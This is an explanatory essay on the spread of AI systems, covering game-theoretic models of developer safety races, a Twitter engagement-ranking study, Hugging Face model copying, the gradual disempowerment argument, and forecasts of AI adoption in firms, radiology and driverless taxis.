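- *Always safe* means paying for safety precautions in every round.
- *Always unsafe* means skipping the precautions and working faster, at the risk of a disaster that wipes out the developer's earnings.
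- *Conditionally safe* means starting safely and then doing whatever the rival did in the previous round.

Developers earn a little from their products in each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. Developers who tie for first share the prize. Developers with low average earnings tend to copy the strategies of those with high earnings, so successful strategies spread.

In one case the researchers examine, the race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed, and the prize is 10,000. The product market is worth 4 a round, safety costs 1 a round, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast. An unsafe developer has a 50 percent chance of being caught in each round, and if caught, it earns nothing from its products in that round.

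Two safe developers each average 50 per round from the prize and 2 from products, minus 1 for safety, for a total of 51. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, so each averages 75 from the prize and 1.5 from products, for a total of 76.5. If the risk of disaster over the whole race is 60 percent, they keep these earnings only 40 percent of the time, which lowers their average to 30.6. The table gives each developer's average earnings per round at three levels of risk, calculated from Han and colleagues' formulas.

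| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.2 | 121.0 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 |

At a 60 percent risk, the developers face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as the two firms in the basic adoption game. Imitation makes the problem worse. In a population of 99 safe developers and one unsafe developer, a safe developer that compares its earnings with the unsafe one's has about a 73 percent chance of switching to unsafe development.

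At 90 percent, an unsafe developer does worse than a safe one when the rival is safe, so safety usually spreads. At 20 percent, two unsafe developers score higher than two safe ones, and unsafe development spreads. For short races, where the prize far outweighs the earnings from products, two thresholds separate the three outcomes. If s is the relative speed of unsafe work and p is the risk of disaster, developers do better together by being safe when

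p > 1 − 1/s

but imitation leads them to safety only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent, and regulation helps between them. Below 33 percent, the model implies that forcing developers to be safe would lower their earnings, and above 78 percent they tend to become safe anyway. Adding competitors extends the range in which regulation helps, because it becomes more likely that an unsafe one wins.

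Monitoring alone would achieve little in the short race. Even if a lone unsafe developer were caught every round, it would lose all its product income but still average 60 a round from the prize. At a 60 percent risk, imitation would favour safety only if fines averaged at least about 19 a round. A later paper from this line of research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), found that punishing all unsafe conduct could suppress useful innovation in low-risk races. Punishing unsafe conduct only by developers who had voluntarily promised to be safe avoided this problem.

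In very long races, earnings from products matter more than the distant prize, and safe strategies spread more easily. Han and colleagues find that when the risk in these races is low, regulators could raise developers' average earnings by encouraging more risk-taking.

Two assumptions make the case against regulation look stronger than it is. First, the measure of welfare includes only the developers, so it leaves out harm to the public. Second, the model scores developers by their average earnings per round, which rewards speed. Over a whole race with a 20 percent risk, two safe developers earn 5,100 each, while two unsafe ones earn an average of 4,080 each. The unsafe pair scores higher only because it finishes in 67 rounds instead of 100. Finishing sooner is a real benefit if the developers can use the time saved to start something equally profitable.

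The model gives precise conditions under which competition favours careless developers, but it contains no data on real races. It also doesn't show that carelessness produces selfish AI, since a careless developer might build an obedient system that fails dangerously.

### Ranking for engagement

Twitter's ranking software offers evidence from a real narrow system. It predicted which posts a user would reply to, share or linger on. In the company's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a simple list of recent posts. Milli and colleagues tested whether the ranking also showed people what they said they wanted.

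Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten posts that the ranking software would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts, mixed together in random order.

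The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the recent ones, measured in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings of recent posts varied.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 SD |
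| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average ranked post at about the 68th percentile of recent posts for anger. The difference in what people wanted to see was much smaller and slightly favoured ranking overall, although users objected to the software's choice of political posts.

The researchers also picked the ten posts that each person said they most wanted to see. These posts were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the selection left out posts from the reader's opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Choosing posts this way could therefore reduce anger while showing people fewer opposing views.

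Selection acts on both the posts and the software. The software promotes posts that attract engagement, and the company has a reason to keep software that holds people's attention. Angry posts attract engagement, so political anger can spread even if nobody wants more of it, just as accuracy collapsed in the simulated market that charged agents for each token. The result also complicates Cowen's assumption that people will spread AIs that please them, because what holds people's attention can differ from what they say they want.

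The study does not show that competition between platforms caused the problem. A monopoly paid by advertisers would also want people's attention. Separating the effects of competition from those of advertising would require comparing similar platforms that face different amounts of competition. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They reported their feelings immediately after each post, so we don't know how long the effects last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility, though they couldn't detect whether ranking had changed what people chose to post.

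### What changes when developers copy a model?

Biologists can study selection by comparing parents with offspring. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) applies a similar approach to 1.86 million AI models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many are modified versions of earlier ones, so the researchers could draw family trees. They compared the labels and documents attached to each model, treating these as its genes.

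Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, as expected if models inherit traits. But models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would tend to make these sibling models less alike, so developers must often have been changing models in similar ways.

Three of these changes stood out:

- *Licences became looser.* About 15 percent of adapted models had a different licence from their parent. The changes usually replaced commercial or restrictive terms with more permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original licence.
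- *Documentation became shorter.* Parents' documents were about twice as long as their offspring's on average, and about 30 percent of adapted models had documents that included a phrase such as "automatically generated".
- *Models covered fewer languages.* The labels moved strongly towards English alone.

The first two changes could weaken safeguards by dropping limits on use and leaving the next developer with less information. But the data come from the models' labels and don't measure their behaviour. A model with a short document may be safe, and one with a permissive licence may still refuse dangerous requests.

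The study also shows how traits change during copying more clearly than it shows selection. If every developer who adapts a model uses a tool that automatically writes a short document, short documents will become common even if users never prefer them. To demonstrate selection, researchers would have to find that models with short documents or loose licences attract more users or more copies than otherwise similar models. Developers make the changes deliberately or through their tools, which fits Boudry and Friederich's account of directed evolution better than it fits a struggle between selfish programs.

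Counting models can also mislead about which traits are popular. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measured licences by downloads and found that the most open ones were losing share, mainly to licences that restrict how people may use a model. A count of models could still show the opposite. If one restricted model has 900,000 downloads and nine open copies have 100,000 between them, open models make up 90 percent of the models but only 10 percent of the downloads.

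### Losing influence without a powerful AI

Competition could also harm society without making any AI selfish. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence through many separate decisions to replace them with AI. This could happen without any AI system seizing power or a group of systems planning it together.

The argument starts from the fact that economies and states depend on people. Pay for work makes up about 60 percent of American economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Workers can strike, customers can take their money elsewhere, and a government that relies on taxing wages has a reason to keep its population productive. If AI did most of the work, a strike would stop very little, and the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. People might still vote, but leaders would need their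 cooperation less.

Competition would make it hard to resist handing decisions to AI. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision could lose business to faster rivals, and states and cultural organisations would face similar pressures. Companies that profited from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for governments to protect human jobs. People might grow richer for a time, through investments or government payments, while losing control over what the economy produced.

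The argument applies only weakly to most narrow systems. Kulveit and colleagues note that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, leaving people free to move into other work. The danger they describe begins when AI can replace people in nearly all cognitive work, and a weather model does little to bring that about. Many narrow systems together could reduce human influence within one field, as trading programs have in the fastest share trading, but workers and voters would still have power elsewhere.

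The strongest reply is that a slow problem gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that society will understand the danger much better once it starts to appear, and could use capable, trustworthy AI to help deal with it. A sudden takeover might leave no chance to act, so preparing for one is more urgent. The post adds that handing some decisions to such AI could increase people's effective control, since human leaders can be selfish and incompetent.

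*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that human influence will slowly decline. Accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include many ways a loss of influence can reinforce itself but almost none for people to reverse it. Historically, new technologies have led to political conflict as well as adoption. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise long before AI can replace them, and their resistance could change which systems firms and governments adopt.

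Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance, but they think it could fail because losing power in one part of society weakens people in the others. The reply therefore depends on when people resist. Workers who still earn half of national income can put far more pressure on a government than workers who earn a tenth. Prosperity could hide the change until late, so waiting is safe only if people watch for early signs. Labour's share of income is one of the easiest signs to track, and Kulveit and colleagues report that in the United States it had stayed near 60 percent for more than a century.

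## How well can the spread of AI systems be forecast?

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks American firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it in six months. The firms' expectations are among the few AI forecasts with known results, and they have been fairly accurate. Forecasts from 2016 about radiologists and driverless cars were much less accurate because the forecasters focused on what the technology could do and overlooked other obstacles.

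### Firms' forecasts of their own use

At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Allen found that actual use at the end of June was in line with that expectation. Both figures come from the old question, about using AI "in producing goods or services".

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* allows a similar test under the broader wording. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI and 22 percent expected to use it within six months. The six Census results that Kent Applied lists for six months later, May to July 2026, average 21.1 percent.

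An error of one point is limited evidence that firms forecast well, because most of the firms using AI in mid-2026 were probably already using it when they made the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been only three points out. Firms expected AI use to rise by four points and it rose by about three, so they overestimated growth by nearly a third.

Firms' forecasts then became too cautious. CRE Daily's *AI Adoption Slows, Concentrates in US Knowledge Sectors* reports WeWork's analysis of the Census data. The gain in AI adoption that firms expected over the next six months fell from 4.7 percentage points in January 2026 to 2.8 in July. With adoption at 21.7 percent in July, that implied a rate of 24.5 percent in January 2027, but the rate had already reached 24.6 percent by early October 2026.

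Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, found similar swings between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and then close to expectations. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports an average error within 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries. An error of two points is small at today's adoption rates but would have been more than half of the 2023 rate. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 percent. The error was only about half a percentage point, but firms had expected nearly twice the actual growth.

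Some of the forecasts can't be scored because the survey question changed. In the summer of 2025, firms were asked to forecast their use of AI in production six months ahead. By the time those forecasts came due, the Census Bureau was asking about use in any business function, and the reported rate had jumped from about 10 to 18 percent, so even a perfect forecast would have looked about eight points too low. The switch to "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 creates the same problem for forecasts made that spring and summer, though the rate fell by only 0.4 points then.

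A forecast of the national total can also be right by accident. If four firms in a hundred plan to start using AI and only one does, while two others buy a chatbot on impulse, the total rises by three percentage points, close to the forecast of four, even though three of the four plans failed. The published rates don't show how often this happens.

Firms may find it harder to forecast what AI will do for them. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with later data on their industries. In industries where firms had wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall significantly relative to other industries. The data cover whole industries, so changes at the firms that adopted AI could be missed.

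### Radiologists after ten years

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added, "It might be ten years", as quoted in Inside Story. Both deadlines have now passed. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Radiology is also one of the best-paid specialties in medicine. Mousa puts radiologists' average income that year at $520,000, and Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, puts it at $571,000.

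Hinton's remark combined a forecast about capability with an assumption about jobs. The capability forecast was too early but not absurd. By 2017, a free model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on test images more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most models could answer only one question about one type of scan, and their accuracy could drop by up to 20 percentage points on images from another hospital. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* now describes AI that matches or exceeds physicians' performance. So the forecast looks much better over ten years than over five, at least for reading images.

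The next obstacle was getting permission for software to work without a doctor. The FDA holds such software to a much higher standard than software that assists a doctor. The maker of autonomous software must show, for example, that it will reject a blurred image. Some malpractice insurers won't cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth, a radiologist at the software company Rad AI, reports that health system leaders think AI could already replace large parts of radiology if regulations allowed it. Seth considers this premature.

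The assumption about jobs also ignored demand and the rest of a radiologist's work. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that, and the remaining work grew in proportion to the number of scans, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once scans had risen by 56 percent (1/0.64 = 1.56). Scans have risen that much before. Digital systems replaced film in the early 2000s and made reading faster, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

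The 36 percent figure is old, and many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. If reading takes 80 percent of a radiologist's time, the number of scans would have to rise fivefold to offset its automation. Growing demand therefore protects these radiologists much less, and they depend more on rules that require a doctor's signature.

### Carmakers' missed dates

Carmakers and taxi firms set even clearer deadlines. In 2016 Ford planned to have driverless cars in a commercial ride service in 2021, and Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expected driverless cars to provide most of Lyft's rides by that year. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Driverless cars provided about 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster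 Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Limited capability was the first obstacle to driverless cars. Waymo opened a driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, but a car that can handle one carefully mapped area can't necessarily handle a different city, snow or a freeway. Cost was the next obstacle. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022, when Ford judged that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off. Getting permission caused much less of the early delay, since Arizona had welcomed the companies, although Cruise's service in California later ended when it lost permission to operate there. Demand had hardly been tested by 2021 because so few cars were available.

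Later industry forecasts were more cautious. In 2023, S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous vehicle reality check* ruled out widespread use for the next decade. Goldman Sachs' *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* expects fully autonomous cars to make up about 2.5 percent of new car sales in 2030. It also lowered its forecast for cars that let the driver look away in some conditions, from about 12 to 10 percent. Taxi fleets could still grow quickly under this forecast, because a taxi carries far more passengers than a private car.

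### Extending a curve

The simplest forecasting method is to assume that recent growth will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of American ride-hailing trips would be driverless in 2027 and 2030. Dan Mayland, a professional "superforecaster" (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), started from the 0.27 percent figure and assumed that the share would roughly double each year. The table shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption.

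| Growth in the share each year | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 2 times (Mayland's forecast) | 2.2% | 17.3% |
| 3 times | 7.3% | More than 100% |

The median expert on the panel forecast 7.3 percent for 2027, the figure that tripling every year would produce. Tripling can't continue until 2030, so anyone who accepts this forecast also has to estimate when growth will slow. Early data are little help in estimating this, as the Census curves showed.

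Besides extrapolating the trend, Mayland checked the definition of a driverless car, since a change in the industry standard could change the result even if nothing changed on the road. He also did a pre-mortem, in which he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. It might be too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla could make its existing cars driverless with a software update, or too high if a serious accident led to new restrictions. A single year without growth would halve his figure for 2030.

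None of these forecasts has reached its target date. Waymo's weekly rides in California grew by half in the year to September 2026, which is closest to the growth rate in the table's top row. National growth may have been faster because Waymo entered new cities, but the experts' forecast of 7.3 percent now looks too high.

### Historical comparison

Forecasters can also look at how long earlier technologies took to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

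The 45-year lag measures how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it takes for most firms there to use it. AI software can reach nearly every country over the internet within days, so adding 45 years to the date of an AI breakthrough would be a mistake. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the lags between rich and poor countries had shrunk, but the gap in how heavily they used each technology had grown. This finding is more relevant to AI, which the business surveys also found had arrived early but was used lightly.

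The main difficulty in forecasting the spread of an AI system is choosing the right comparison, so history is more useful for ruling out extreme forecasts than for predicting a date. Mammography software spread across the country within about a decade, but automated screening for diabetic eye disease hardly spread at all, even though the first had looked like a good guide to the second in 2018. A forecaster who used either as a guide to AI weather models would have underestimated how quickly agencies adopted them.

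### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. Several of its questions concern adoption. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* reports the experts' forecasts that people would use generative AI in 4 percent of American work hours in 2025 and 8 percent in 2027. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports forecasts of 18 percent for 2030 and of 20 percent of ride-hailing trips being driverless that year.

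A median forecast can hide a lot of uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Surveying more experts would measure the disagreement more precisely, but it wouldn't make any single expert more certain.

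The panel is too new to have much of a record on adoption, and Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting in general has few resolved forecasts to learn from. Older surveys have been too unstable to be a good basis for planning. Between two large surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

The exact terms of a question can also affect the answers. The median expert put the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 at about 20 percent. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute recognises a solution only if it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so a solution would have to appear by the end of 2028 to count.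 Mayland, who put the chance at 40 percent, told the Forecasting Research Institute that this rule might explain the panel's lower figure. If so, the 20 percent partly reflects the Clay Institute's rule as well as the panel's view of AI's ability.

If the experts were too optimistic about taxis, one reason could be that they tied adoption too closely to progress in AI, as Mayland suspects. He compares AI's capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges.

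### Models of task costs

The break-even studies of computer vision start from costs instead of past growth, which makes them better at predicting where a system will spread than when. They can be used to predict that a large bakery is more likely to buy a system than a small one, and that a shared system will reach more firms than one that each firm builds for itself. To get dates, Svanberg and colleagues had to assume how fast shared systems would spread.

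Nobody has checked these models' predictions against firms' later purchases, but the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues allows a rough test. In the model of Li and colleagues, more than 99.99 percent of firms would gain nothing by building their own vision system. Yet about 20 percent of the firms in the survey used AI to process images. Most of them probably bought a product or used a general-purpose model, so the survey doesn't refute the cost estimates. But anyone who had used the model's result to forecast how many firms would use such AI would have guessed far too low. Forecasts made this way can depend more on the assumption about how firms will obtain a system than on any figure for wages or data.

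### Will AI remove its own obstacles?

A dispute about how far better AI can speed up its own adoption underlies many of these forecasts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Methods can improve very fast while changes in how people work still take decades. Their main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rearranged their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

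The case for rapid diffusion is that AI, unlike electricity, could help install itself. A sufficiently capable AI could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, collect the missing documents and train the staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms would find it easy to adopt an AI that works like a remote employee, because they already know how to manage employees. In the break-even test, the cost of reorganising, R, would fall towards zero. Firms that refused to change could also lose customers to new firms built around AI.

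Economists also disagree on this point. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how soon it would arrive. Faster progress in the laboratory therefore won't resolve the disagreement by itself.

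Both sides are probably right about different obstacles. AI can do more of the work of writing code and sorting records each year, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Driverless cars also have to cover hundreds of millions of miles before their fatal crash rate can be estimated with much confidence. Rules fall somewhere in between, because governments can change them quickly when they want to. Ukraine did so for drones in wartime, but an American hospital has no comparable reason to let software sign its reports.

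This suggests that narrow systems will spread quickly if they are pure software, cause little harm when they fail and need no outside approval, while driverless taxis and medical software that works without a doctor will spread slowly. The following observations would help show which account is closer to the truth.

| What to watch | Expected if diffusion is slow | Expected if diffusion is rapid |
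|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2027 | Near or below the panel's 8% | Well above 8% |
| Use after a much better model appears | Little change outside software for years | A jump within months, including in regulated fields |
| Systems that need a new workflow, such as eye screening in small clinics | Remain rare unless payment improves | Spread without extra payment |
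| Time to open a driverless service in a new city | Stays about the same from city to city | Falls sharply |
| Productivity at firms that adopt | Rises years later, after reorganisation | Rises soon after adoption |

According to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), general-purpose technologies usually bring better capabilities and lower costs first, then broad adoption and investment, and then measurable gains in productivity. Rapid diffusion would keep this order but shorten the gaps, so the time between stages is a better measure of diffusion speed than a rise in any one of them.

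Some proposed warning signs would be consistent with both accounts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI can independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Both would be important, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that both had happened and still expect hospitals and taxi regulators to move slowly.

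### A worked forecast for Waymo

A forecaster can combine these methods by breaking an outcome into conditions that must all hold. One example is the claim that Waymo's driverless taxis will provide at least 10 percent of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2030. Driverless cars provided 0.27 percent in the last quarter of 2024, so the share would have to grow 37-fold, or by about 83 percent a year. The probabilities below are judgements, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier conditions hold.

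- *Capability, 90 percent.* Waymo's cars can drive safely in most large American cities. They already operate in 14 and had a low rate of reported collisions in California, but Waymo kept them off freeways there for more than two months in 2026.
- *Permission, 80 percent.* Governments allow the service in enough large markets. California approved a major expansion in August 2026, but one bad crash could reverse such decisions, as it did for Cruise.
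- *Cost, 50 percent.* Waymo and its partners can afford to build and run enough cars. The required growth is well above the 50 percent that Waymo managed in California in the past year, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo still loses billions of dollars a year.
- *Demand, 80 percent.* Enough riders choose the cars. Ridership is at a record, but nearly half of the miles driven in California were without a passenger, perhaps because the fleet had outgrown demand.

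The chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.288

or about 29 percent. The next table changes one estimate at a time across a plausible range and leaves the others alone.

| Condition | Plausible range | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 75–97% | 24–31% |
| Permission | 60–90% | 22–32% |
| Cost | 25–75% | 14–43% |
| Demand | 70–90% | 25–32% |

Of the four estimates, cost affects the forecast most because it is the least certain. The formula treats all four alike, so doubling any one of them would double the result. Another month of studying collision statistics could improve the forecast by only a few points.

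The multiplication works only if the estimates are conditional, meaning that each one assumes the earlier conditions have been met. A forecaster might put the overall chance of permission at 72 percent but raise it to 80 percent once the cars have proved safe. Multiplying 90 percent by 72 percent would count the doubt about safety twice. Long chains also tend to make forecasts too pessimistic. Eight conditions at 85 percent each give only 27 percent, even though each looks likely, so a forecaster who keeps adding conditions can make almost any outcome seem improbable.

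That bias may partly explain why this forecast is more pessimistic than the panel's. The panel's median of 20 percent means that at least half of the experts expected driverless taxis to have a fifth or more of the market by 2030. The panel's question also covered every company, and Tesla or another rival could supply many of the trips. The choice of threshold matters too, since a 5 percent share for Waymo would require growth of about 63 percent a year, much closer to its recent rate in California.

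Knowing the full cost of a ride, including cleaning, charging, repairs and empty miles, would narrow the forecast range for cost more than anything else. Alphabet doesn't publish this figure, so forecasters outside the company have to guess.
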